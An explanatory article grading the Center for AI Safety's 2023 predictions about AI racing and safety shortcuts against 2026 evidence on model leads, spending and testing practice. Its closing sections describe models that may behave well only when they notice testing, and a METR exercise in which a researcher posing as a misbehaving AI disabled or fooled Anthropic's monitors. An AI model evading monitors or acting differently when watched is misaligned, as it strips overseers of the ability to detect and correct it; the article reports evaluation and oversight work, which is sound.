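# How the Center for AI Safety's 2023 predictions about AI racing and automation have fared through 2026

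## What did the Center for AI Safety predict in 2023, and how can it be checked?

The Center for AI Safety is a San Francisco nonprofit that researches the dangers of artificial intelligence, helps other people enter the field and argues for safety standards. Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, and Oliver Zhang founded it in 2022. On its website, under the heading *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, the Center says it believes AI could bring profound benefits but warns that many basic safety problems remain unsolved. It had a small staff of "more than a dozen" in September 2023, according to Time's profile *Dan Hendrycks*. The Center had drawn wide attention that May with its one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which ranked the danger of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of professors and the heads of major AI companies signed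 it.

Two papers came out in 2023, one before that statement and one after. In March, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023; "the natural selection paper") argued that competition would shape AI systems much as it shapes living things, and that people would not like the result. In June, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023; "the Overview") sorted the dangers into four groups: malicious use, an AI race, accidents inside organisations, and AIs that escape control. The predictions about racing and automation come from the second group, which draws heavily on the natural selection paper. Both papers use "AI race" to mean a rivalry in which developers or states speed up building and deploying AI because they fear falling behind.

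Hendrycks has seen that rivalry up close as a safety adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI, which named him to the role in 2023. Constantin (2026) reported in *DealBook AGI panel* that at a New York conference in November 2026, Hendrycks called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, and that the moderator said he had been advising several AI companies until hours earlier.

### The argument, step by step

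Hendrycks and colleagues first argue that companies often race to offer the first product instead of the safest one, because being first gives them an advantage. They begin with Microsoft, which launched its AI-powered search engine in February 2023. Its chief executive announced that a race had begun, and within weeks the chatbot had threatened users. A Microsoft executive had told colleagues by email that it would be a fatal error to worry then about things they could fix later. The paper also gives two older examples. Ford planned to design and build the Pinto in 25 months to hold off foreign rivals, and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in rear collisions. Boeing hurried an updated aircraft to market to compete with Airbus, and 346 people died in two crashes.

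Safety work takes time, so a developer with rigorous procedures releases later than one without them and may lose its customers. The Center for AI Safety writes that many employees at AI developers care about safety, but that such values "do not stand a chance against evolutionary pressures".

Companies that buy AI face the same pressure. Once a machine does a task more cheaply than a person, an employer who keeps the person will struggle to compete, like a clothing maker still using manual looms. Companies then cut the cost of checking the work. In a scenario from the natural selection paper, overseers inspect what the AIs produce, find nothing to correct for months or years, and stop inspecting. By then, the AIs doing the work are agents, systems that carry out many steps towards a goal with little human input. Their owners give them vague goals, bank accounts and the power to hire and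 fire.

Armed forces automate to gain speed, but faster combat leaves too little time for human decisions, which creates pressure to automate more. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the danger to the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and a trillion dollars of share value vanished in minutes. They call the military version a "flash war", in which automated attacks and counter-attacks escalate faster than people can intervene.

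Developers build on their successful AIs and imitate those of successful rivals, so the AIs that spread are those that help their owners compete. Hendrycks argues that this meets the standard conditions for natural selection, and that the winning traits may be unpleasant. For example, an AI told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one that must never break it. Both papers call such traits selfish, meaning that they spread an AI or its influence at human expense, whether or not the AI intends it. If this process went far enough, AIs would run most of the economy and design their own successors, and people would be unable to take back control.

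Anyone can look up the cases behind the early steps, but the last step rests mostly on an analogy with biology. The economist Tyler Cowen objected to it early on, in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023). He asked why Hendrycks had built no formal model, when evolutionary biology and economics have many, and why he jumped to such extreme conclusions without one. The complaint is fair. Some selection will surely act on a product that companies copy and sell, but how strong it must be to override the developers' choices is a matter of quantity. Hendrycks grants in his conclusion that the intensity of the pressure is the open question.

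### Why rivals rush when neither wants to

All this rests on the collective action problem, a concept from game theory. AI Safety Book's *Collective Action Problems*, a chapter of Hendrycks's later textbook, defines it as a situation in which agents who each act rationally in their own interest can together produce an outcome that none of them wants. The example below shows this with two developers. Its numbers are invented and come from neither paper; a higher number is better for the developer who gets it.

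| | Developer B is careful | Developer B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **Developer A rushes** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by rushing. A does better by rushing in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both rush and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both were careful. A mutual promise to be careful does not help by itself, because each side gains by breaking it. The incentives have to change, for example through a penalty on whoever rushes.

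*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) had already described how competition can lead AI companies to invest less in responsible development than they otherwise would. But the paper was more hopeful. It argued that many companies would prefer a level of risk closer to what is best for society, and it named five factors that make cooperation more likely.

The Overview has a starker military version, which uses hypothetical figures, not estimates. Leaders believe that giving weapons more autonomy carries a 10% chance of losing control of them, with extinction as a possible result, and that holding back carries a 99% chance of losing a war. The Overview predicts that rational leaders would accept the 10% risk. On those figures, and if automation removes the risk of defeat, a leader would hold back only if extinction counted as roughly ten times as bad as losing (0.99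 divided by 0.10). If the chance of defeat were 50%, extinction would need to count as only five times as bad.

The table is just as sensitive. If a rushed product hurts its own maker enough, through lawsuits or lost customers, a lone rusher might get 2.5 instead of 4. A would then do best by being careful as long as B is careful too, and both can stay careful if they trust each other. If either expects the other to rush, both will still rush. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, a primer on the subject, also distinguishes situations where individual and collective interests diverge from those where they converge, and notes that cooperation is generally easier when they converge. Hendrycks and colleagues mostly assume that AI belongs in the first group. Their own cases are less clear. A jury found Ford liable for deaths and injuries in the Pinto, so haste eventually hurt Ford as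 well.

### The claims

The predictions cover the pressure on companies and armed forces, how they respond, and the eventual effects on everyone else. The list below uses the papers' own phrases.

| Concerns | Claim | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | "Competitive pressure is fueling a corporate AI race" | Overview |
| Pressure | Corporations "will face pressure to replace humans with AIs" | Overview |
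| Pressure | The pace of war would "pressure militaries to hand over decisive control" | Overview |
| Conduct | Some developers "will be tempted to take shortcuts on safety" | Natural selection paper |
| Conduct | Even careful companies are likely to be "swept along by competitive pressures" | Overview |
| Conduct | "oversight will be removed in the name of efficiency" | Natural selection paper |
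| Conduct | Militaries "are taking steps toward delegating life-or-death decisions to AIs" | Overview |
| Conduct | Developers "are already selecting AIs with increasingly selfish traits" | Overview |
| Outcome | Humans may be "no longer the driving force behind AI development" | Overview |
| Outcome | "AIs could lead to mass unemployment" | Overview |
| Outcome | Ceding power to AIs "could lead to human enfeeblement" | Overview |
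| Outcome | AI-controlled weapons "could lead to a flash war" | Overview |
| Outcome | People would become "a displaced, second-class species" | Natural selection paper |

The Center for AI Safety generally expressed less certainty about more serious outcomes. It wrote that corporations "will" face pressure, that careful companies are "likely" to give way, and that mass unemployment "could" follow. It used firmer language for the displacement of humanity, but made that prediction depend on several conditions, chiefly that competition stays intense and that nobody does much about it.

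Hendrycks and colleagues make their strongest claim after describing the military and corporate races. In their view, failing to coordinate and stop these races would be "the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe", meaning one from which humanity could not recover. This ranks racing above every other cause but doesn't estimate the total risk, so it could be true whether that risk was 50% or 0.1%.

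### Why they are hard to grade

Neither paper attaches a date to its outcomes. The Overview says it is not known when AI will be able to do everything a human worker does, but that it would be unwise to rule out this happening soon. The nearest thing to a date is in the natural selection paper, where Hendrycks reports that many leading researchers expect AIs to surpass people in many ways "within the next few decades or even sooner". This is other researchers' forecast of AI's abilities, and it does not say when unemployment or war would follow.

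The papers also give no probabilities. The Overview sets a target of reducing existential risk to below something like 0.001% per century, but does not estimate the current risk. Outside the papers, Hendrycks put his "p(doom)", the chance of catastrophe from AI, above 80% in 2023 and said it had been lower in the past, according to If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*. Nobody can check such a number against a record of past cases, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

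A prediction that something "could" happen, with no date given, is consistent with almost any period in which it doesn't. If the true chance of a flash war were 2% a year, three years would pass without one about 94 times in 100. Even if it were 20% a year, an extremely high risk, three years would pass without one about half the time. So the absence of a catastrophe between 2023 and 2026 counts against only the most extreme readings of the claims about outcomes. The Center for AI Safety was also trying to prevent what it described, so if governments had stopped the race in 2024 and nothing bad had happened, that would not have shown that the warning was wrong.

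The paper takes a risk manager's approach. It describes what could go wrong, without predicting that all of it will, and calls some of its catastrophes "mutually incompatible". For instance, a permanent human dictatorship rules out a world in which AIs have displaced their human rulers. Counting how many of the scenarios have happened would therefore be a poor test.

The strength of the wording also varies. The line about removing oversight comes from a story that Hendrycks labels fictional, speculative and "far from certain", though he also introduces it as the realistic one of a pair. It is fairer to grade the general claim behind it, which the Overview states outside any story: that there are strong pressures to reduce human oversight. The Center for AI Safety's short web version of the Overview says without qualification that the race for progress "comes at the expense of safety", while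 the full paper is more cautiously worded. The word "selfish" raises a different problem. An AI that automates a task and leaves many people jobless counts as selfish under the definition given, whatever it was built to do. Any successful automation would then confirm the claim, so a useful test has to look for something narrower, such as deception or resistance to being switched off.

Cause is the hardest part of the predictions to check. The papers predict that competition will make certain things happen, but the same things can happen without it. A company may lay off staff because it hired too many, or skip a test because the test no longer measures anything. Hendrycks's main evidence that competition "has been eroding safety" has this problem. He traces the shift from programs like Deep Blue, the IBM chess machine of 1997, whose rules people could read and explain, to systems that teach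 themselves and that nobody fully understands. Transparency did decline, but the newer methods also worked far better, which would have given even a single developer with no rivals a reason to adopt them. Similarly, an AI accident would not prove that there was a race, because disasters can happen with little competition. The Overview itself has a chapter on such disasters, including Chernobyl and the Challenger space shuttle.

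Better evidence of cause would be a company changing its plans just after a rival's release, or a policy that lists competitors as grounds for relaxing a rule. Executives' explanations are useful but need care, because "our rivals left us no choice" is a convenient excuse for a decision they wanted to make anyway.

### Four grades and a worked example

With those difficulties in view, each prediction can receive one of four grades.

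- **Held**: what the claim describes has happened, and good evidence ties it to competition.
- **Partly held**: it has happened only in some places or to a limited degree, or it has happened in full but the cause is unclear.
- **Untested**: the conditions under which the claim would show itself have not yet arrived, or the available evidence would look much the same whether it was true or false.
- **Looks wrong**: the conditions have arrived and events have gone the other way. "Looks" is there because a claim without a deadline can always come true later.

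The first claim in the list is that competitive pressure is fuelling a corporate AI race. The claim is in the present tense, so checking it doesn't mean waiting for a future date. Because it is about pressure, it can be true even if nobody has been harmed. Supporting it requires evidence that developers go faster than they would choose to without rivals.

In September 2026 the heads of two leading developers, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, called for AI development to slow down, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Researchers who spoke to Huo (2026), in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, said that the leading companies were too focused on racing towards more capable and autonomous systems while safety fell behind. The executives' appeal is more telling, because a company that wanted to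 slow down and felt free to do so could do it without asking others to. A developer in the bottom right corner of the table would be expected to ask the whole field to slow down, because it would prefer to be in the top left and cannot get there alone.

A less flattering reading is that a company near the front asks for a slowdown to stop its rivals from catching up. That motive is itself a fear of being overtaken, so the pressure exists on either reading, and the claim held.

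The same evidence would not justify that grade for the claim about shortcuts on safety, because neither researchers' worry that safety is falling behind nor an appeal for a slowdown shows that any company dropped a test it would otherwise have run. Showing that would require records of what developers tested, for how long, and what their rivals were doing at the time.

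## Has competition between AI developers intensified?

Rival developers' actions are fairly easy to document because companies announce their models and the largest ones report their spending. The Overview attributes the AI race to nations and corporations that feel they "must rapidly build and deploy AIs" to keep their positions. The appeals for a slowdown in September 2026 are good evidence that some executives feel this way. But they could have felt the same in 2023, and they could be mistaken, so it is worth checking whether the gap between rivals has narrowed and what happens to a company that falls behind.

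### How long a lead lasts

Comparing models from 2023 to 2026 requires a common scale, because the tests that separated the models of 2023 are too easy for those of 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built one called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines results from dozens of benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Many models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks, so Epoch can estimate how hard each benchmark is relative to the others. A model scores higher for doing well on the harder ones.

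The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. When the index launched, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling in the length of task a model could complete, as measured by the evaluator METR.

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. No model since has led for a third as long. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models between that date and June 2026, which led for a median of about seven weeks.

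That count treats any rise in the estimated score as a change of leader, even when the rise is smaller than the margin of error. The most recent change is an example. In the June scores, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 0.3 points. In the scores of 1 September, Epoch AI had Fable 5 ahead by 0.8 points and dated its lead from 9 June, although each score has a margin of error of roughly three points either way. A week later, a second index, from Artificial Analysis (2026), had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first.

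The seven-week figure also applies to individual models, and a company's new model can overtake one of the company's earlier models. The table below uses the September scores and groups consecutive leading models by company.

| Leading company | Took the lead | Held it for about |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 | 50 weeks |
| Anthropic | February 2024 | 6 weeks |
| OpenAI | April 2024 | 10 weeks |
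| Anthropic | June 2024 | 12 weeks |
| OpenAI | September 2024 | 28 weeks |
| Google | March 2025 | 2 to 3 weeks |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | 31 weeks |
| Google | November 2025 | 3 weeks |
| OpenAI | December 2025 | 26 weeks |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | 12 weeks or more |

OpenAI replaced its own leading model eight times. It was ahead for all but about six weeks between September 2024 and June 2026, so the leading company has changed much less often than the leading model. GPT-4's long lead should also be interpreted with caution. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* points out that GPT-4 was an outlier when it launched and that rivals needed a long time to match it.

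Both of Google's leads ended within about three weeks. OpenAI had announced o3, the model that ended the first lead, in December 2024, three months before Google released the model that o3 overtook. OpenAI therefore did not develop o3 in response to that release, though the timing may look like retaliation. A rival's launch can prompt a developer to release a model sooner, but training for that model starts long before the launch.

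### Faster progress, closer rivals

The best models are also improving faster. Epoch AI originally dated the change to April 2024, when the pace nearly doubled. In September 2026, it instead divided models by type and found that ordinary models gained 6 points a year, while reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gained 14.

Most of that speed-up seems to come from a technical advance, the development of reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up on three of four measures. All three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can therefore train models by trial and error. The fourth, a test that allows only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. A company with no rivals would also have wanted reasoning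 models. Competition shows more clearly in how quickly the idea spread. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, and DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic all had their own by the end of February 2025.

The same scores show a more crowded field. At the end of 2023, the closest model to GPT-4 from another company was Anthropic's Claude Instant, which trailed by about five points, or ten months of progress at the pace of the time. By mid-August 2026, five companies (OpenAI, Google, xAI and the Chinese developers Moonshot and Alibaba) had models within seven points of Fable 5, or half a year of progress at the newer, faster pace.

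Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. For each day, Epoch AI measured how long it had been since the best American model was no better than that day's best Chinese model. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, scored between OpenAI's leading models of February and March, which put it four to five months behind.

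Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, still trail the leading closed models. Epoch AI put the gap at four months for January to May 2026, up from three in the period to October 2025. That estimate may be too low, because it counts an open model as level with an older closed one unless the closed one is clearly better. A stricter comparison gives six months. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public tests. Leading companies sometimes hold back their strongest models, which makes the true gap longer by an unknown amount.

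### Why release counts are a poor guide

Counts of new models, a seemingly simpler measure of haste, depend on what counts as new. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), an automated tally of ten developers, lists 21 releases in 2023 and 84 in 2025. It lists 63 OpenAI releases up to September 2026, while SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026), which leaves out minor versions, lists 11 up to June.

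On the narrower count, only two of five developers were speeding up. Anthropic had roughly tripled its yearly rate to six major releases, and OpenAI had more than doubled its rate to five. Google had held steady until a burst in 2026, DeepSeek had kept an even pace, and Meta had stopped making major releases. The totals are small enough that one disputed model can change the result. For example, Epoch AI's table includes Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, which the SwiftAlerts count omits.

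A rising count would be weak evidence of rivalry anyway. SwiftAlerts compiled its figures to test a different explanation, that AI was helping these two companies build the next AI models, and it acknowledges that more money or better management could produce the same curve.

### The spending

Capital investment, such as in data centres, is stronger evidence of competition than major releases, since a company can relabel a minor update as a major release. Amazon, Alphabet (which owns Google), Meta and Microsoft together made about $410 billion in capital investments in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their expected spending for 2026 at $720–740 billion, based on their latest guidance. SpaceX, which now includes xAI, plans to spend up to $88 billion.

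This continues a trend that began soon after GPT-4. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* used company filings for a similar group, with Oracle in place of SpaceX, and found that capital spending grew 70% a year.

The companies are now straining to pay for their investments. According to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), four of the five big spenders, all except Microsoft, had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, meaning that they invested more than their operations brought in. On 30 October, investors' worries about the spending, along with a poor forecast from Intel, helped wipe over $1 trillion off the value of Nasdaq 100 companies. Alphabet would struggle to cut its spending quickly because it has committed to $924 billion of future purchases.

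Some of this spending is not driven by the race between AI developers. Amazon invested $78.7 billion in the third quarter, including $51.1 billion in its cloud business, which rents out computers for ordinary work as well as AI. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI computing power probably doesn't go to the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Much of this computing power already serves paying customers.

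An Amazon executive told investors that spreading the investment over 25 years "might be more convenient", but that the world does not work that way. The company expects its cloud revenue to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Strong demand explains why Amazon is investing, but a supplier with no competitors could make its customers wait, so competition helps explain why Amazon is investing so quickly.

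Competition has intensified among the leading companies, but challenging them has become more expensive, and fewer companies can afford to compete at this scale. Epoch AI found that the five largest cloud companies owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

### A race or a healthy market?

Economists hope to see rivals copy each other's ideas, release better products and invest heavily. Customers have benefited. For example, GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1's score at a cost of $3.26 per task, compared with $7.63.

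A company also doesn't need the best model to find users. In *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, the venture investor Tunguz looked at OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. Models below the state of the art handled 84% of the text. The six most popular delivered about 77% of the best models' performance at 2.5% of Fable 5's price. OpenRouter's users can switch models easily and may care more about price than most buyers do, but the figures are still some evidence against the idea that a company in second place will fail.

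Meta has fallen behind its competitors and survived. In April 2025, its new Llama 4 Maverick was nearly 12 points behind the leading model, or about ten months of progress. Meta could afford to raise its budget because of its advertising revenue, and by August 2026 it was about seven points behind. OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable business, so falling a year behind would probably hurt them far more.

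The September appeals for a slowdown suggest that AI developers are in a race in the Overview's sense, because they indicate that the competitors would prefer everyone to go slower. Phone makers also hurry to release better cameras, but they don't ask governments to make all of them stop. The appeals are better evidence than speed and spending, which can't settle the question alone. Negative cash flow can't settle it either, since a railway company also spends more than it earns while it lays track, and Alphabet expects its data centres to last for 7 to 40 years.

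It also matters who is harmed when developers rush. In a healthy market, a rushed product mostly harms its maker and its buyers, who can learn to avoid it. The harms that worry Hendrycks and colleagues would fall largely on people who had bought nothing, and buyers have little reason to pay extra to protect them. If developers have been spending less time on safety work that customers never see, that would be a stronger sign of a harmful race than any number of releases.

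### Is China racing or following?

No Chinese model has topped the index. A sceptic could say that Chinese companies are following a sensible business strategy, letting American companies pay for discoveries and then catching up cheaply, rather than racing for supremacy.

The size of their training runs supports this. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 10²⁵ calculations to train V4-Pro, its leading model of April 2026. That is less than half its estimate for GPT-4, which came out three years earlier, although V4-Pro scores 23 points higher. By a speculative estimate, xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, took fifty times as much computing as V4-Pro. Nearly all the leading Chinese models through 2025 were also open-weight, and a country racing to keep a decisive technology for itself would be unlikely to release it publicly.

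But American export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy, so it is hard to tell a developer that can't get enough chips from one that doesn't want them. In the four weeks from 16 July 2026, the Chinese companies Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek each released a model that scored higher on the index than any Chinese model from before that date. These releases are strong evidence that Chinese companies are racing each other, but weak evidence about what the Chinese government wants.

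However, fear that China will overtake them can pressure American developers and officials to race even if China is content to follow. A lead of four or five months is small enough to make that fear plausible.

The claim has therefore **partly held**. The leading companies behave as though they must build quickly, and their rivals are closer and their spending is far higher than in 2023. There is less evidence that a company loses its position if it falls behind, at least when it has other income. Among nations, the evidence shows that the United States has kept its lead and that China is a capable follower, but it does not show that China is racing.

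## Have developers cut back on safety testing to release sooner?

Hendrycks and colleagues argued in 2023 that AI developers would skimp on safety. Their evidence was Microsoft's hurried release of a search chatbot and three disasters from other industries. To show Microsoft's attitude to safety, they relied mainly on an email from Sam Schillace, an executive there, about leaving problems to be fixed later.

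The email is evidence of an attitude, but it doesn't identify any test that Microsoft skipped. Fixing things later is also a reasonable way to run a search engine, because a company can change a chatbot on its own servers overnight, which Ford couldn't do with a fuel tank. The attitude becomes dangerous when the first failure does lasting damage, such as a model helping someone make a pathogen, or when the developer can't recall a model because anyone can download it.

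Boeing is the closest match among the industrial cases. It added new software meant to stabilise its updated aircraft, and Hendrycks and colleagues blame the two crashes on inadequate testing and pilot training. Ford, whose president liked to say "Safety doesn't sell", delivered the Pinto ahead of schedule. The remaining case is the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people but had little to do with haste. The plant's owner, a subsidiary of Union Carbide, had neglected maintenance and staff training to save money as profits fell.

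These cases show that commercial pressure can lead to fatal shortcuts, but not how often it does, because all of them ended in disaster and the paper doesn't count the hurried products that turned out fine. Airbus faced the same rivalry as Boeing, so rivalry alone can't explain the Boeing case.

### From six months to a few days

The closest thing to a record of testing times at an AI developer is a Financial Times article about OpenAI from 11 April 2025. It cited eight people familiar with the matter, who said that testing had become less thorough, with less time and fewer resources, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had days to evaluate o3, then OpenAI's next reasoning model, compared with six months for GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. City AM's *OpenAI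 cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less", and adds that testers sometimes had less than a week.

The Decoder also reports that OpenAI had committed to testing what its models can do after fine-tuning, which is further training on specialised material, but had run such tests only on older, less capable models. A model that fails at a dangerous biological task, or refuses it, may succeed after fine-tuning. To find out, testers have to fine-tune the model themselves, which takes custom data and outside experts.

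OpenAI's own documents showed the gap. Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing its tests and risks. The card for o3-mini, a smaller model from early 2025, reports that the older GPT-4o could solve a specific biological task after fine-tuning, but gives no such result for newer models. A more capable model would probably do at least as well, so the old result is a minimum estimate of the danger. The missing results are better evidence of a shortcut than the number of days spent on testing, because a shorter testing period could mean that the company ran the same tests faster.

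OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out there is no agreed standard for fine-tuning tests. A former employee objected that OpenAI tested "checkpoints", versions of a model that it then trains further, so the public gets a model that nobody has tested in its final form. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the released models.

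The comparison with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the change. GPT-4 was an unusually large advance, while o3 built on a type of model OpenAI had already released once. OpenAI had also announced o3 four months before releasing it, so it had time to test earlier versions. But if most of the testing happened on those versions, the claim that they were nearly identical to the final version becomes more important, and outsiders could not check it.

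### Days per model and total effort

A developer can spend less time testing each model without doing less testing overall. By one count, OpenAI had more than doubled its rate of major releases to five a year by mid-2026. One week of testing for each of those models would total five weeks a year, compared with 26 weeks for GPT-4 alone. OpenAI could still have done more testing in those five weeks than in GPT-4's 26 if it had more testers or faster methods. Some of what testers learn about one model also carries over to the next, especially when the next is only slightly better.

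Days of testing per model is becoming a less useful measure as outside evaluators change how they work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, still evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, according to METR's June 2026 progress report. But METR (2026) prefers to assess a whole company at regular intervals. In its first attempt, which began in February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says this included access to the models' raw chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before answering. The companies also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI.

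This has an advantage over a test just before release, which comes too late to catch problems inside the company. Developers use their own models before releasing them, and a model that is good at hacking can do damage inside the company too.

The US government has also caused one delay for testing. According to the Center for AI Safety's own newsletter, OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, so that officials could assess its capabilities, and released it to the public on 9 July (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*). That gave testers more time than OpenAI might have chosen, but it is little evidence of what OpenAI would have done alone.

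Since then, outside evaluators have begun working inside the companies. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that six METR staff would have access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four can publish independently, although OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays. Evaluators who work inside a company for months can learn things that outsiders can't learn from a few days with a finished model.

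### More tests, with gaps

The leading developers also test for more kinds of danger and have added safeguards. For example, they check whether models can carry out AI research on their own or scheme against their developers. Some run human uplift trials, which compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without a model's help. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that safety benchmarks have expanded, but concludes that the infrastructure for responsible AI is still not keeping pace with deployment. Total safety effort can therefore grow while the effort per model, or per user, shrinks.

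Anthropic runs classifiers, AI systems that screen conversations and block help with biological weapons. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply in which the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed strong biological safeguards and the delay of a model called Mythos among the steps that had hurt it commercially. Mowshowitz, a blogger who often criticises the company, agrees that these steps were costly, but thinks that other considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them.

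In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap in its chemical and biological classifiers that it had failed to notice for eleven months, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Many of its rivals lacked this protection, but for most of a year Anthropic's was weaker than the company believed. The gap might have resulted from haste or from ordinary error in a complicated system.

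Longer safety tests would not help much if developers didn't know what to measure. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, which are meant to test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. METR (2026) raised a related problem in its March review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. Models may notice that they are being tested, which would make their good behaviour weak evidence of how they would act elsewhere.

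### What the safety scorecards measure

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, publishes a regular scorecard of AI companies. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts graded each company from A to F in six areas, and the Institute averaged their grades. One area, risk assessment, covers the tests that companies actually ran on their current leading models, regardless of what they had promised.

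| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Risk assessment, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | F |

OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment, but by too small a margin to show in the letter grades. The reviewers credited its broad set of evaluations and its work with various outside testers. About a year earlier, eight people had told the Financial Times that OpenAI's testing was getting worse. Both accounts could be true, because none of the six risk assessment indicators measures how much time testers had.

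The leaders have also improved since 2024. A forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, reports that Anthropic got a C that year and the other five companies assessed, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, got a D+ or lower. Grades mostly rose after that, at least until OpenAI slipped in 2026. They should have fallen if competition had steadily worn down safety practice.

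Among the lowest-graded companies, DeepSeek and Mistral are weaker evidence for the prediction than xAI. They have no published safety framework and never built a serious testing programme that they could cut back, though competition could still explain why they didn't build one. xAI's overall grade fell from D to F, and the reviewers found no procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions.

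The index is an imperfect test of the 2023 claims because it gives credit for things other than testing, such as answering the Institute's own survey and endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence. It is also not fully independent of the Center for AI Safety. The Center's benchmarks are one of the 37 indicators, and one of the seven reviewers, David Krueger, initiated its 2023 statement on extinction.

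### What METR found at Anthropic

A grade shows whether a company ran certain tests. It is harder to judge whether the results justify the company's conclusions, which METR tried to do for Anthropic in October 2026.

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, includes a section on misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be able to do much in secret, that the misalignment it knows about would cause little harm, and that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely. It adds that monitoring and other barriers would probably prevent a catastrophe if some of this were wrong. Anthropic rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

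METR's reviewers agreed with the rating as a best guess, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

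An earlier experiment shows how the risk could be low despite weak monitoring. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the researcher had planned the attacks in private notes, and monitors that also covered those notes would have caught the plan almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same.

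Judging a model safe because its abilities are limited becomes less reliable as models improve. Anthropic has the highest overall safety grade, but if its tests can't detect a higher risk, they will be least useful when the risk is high. This is a more serious criticism than too few days of testing.

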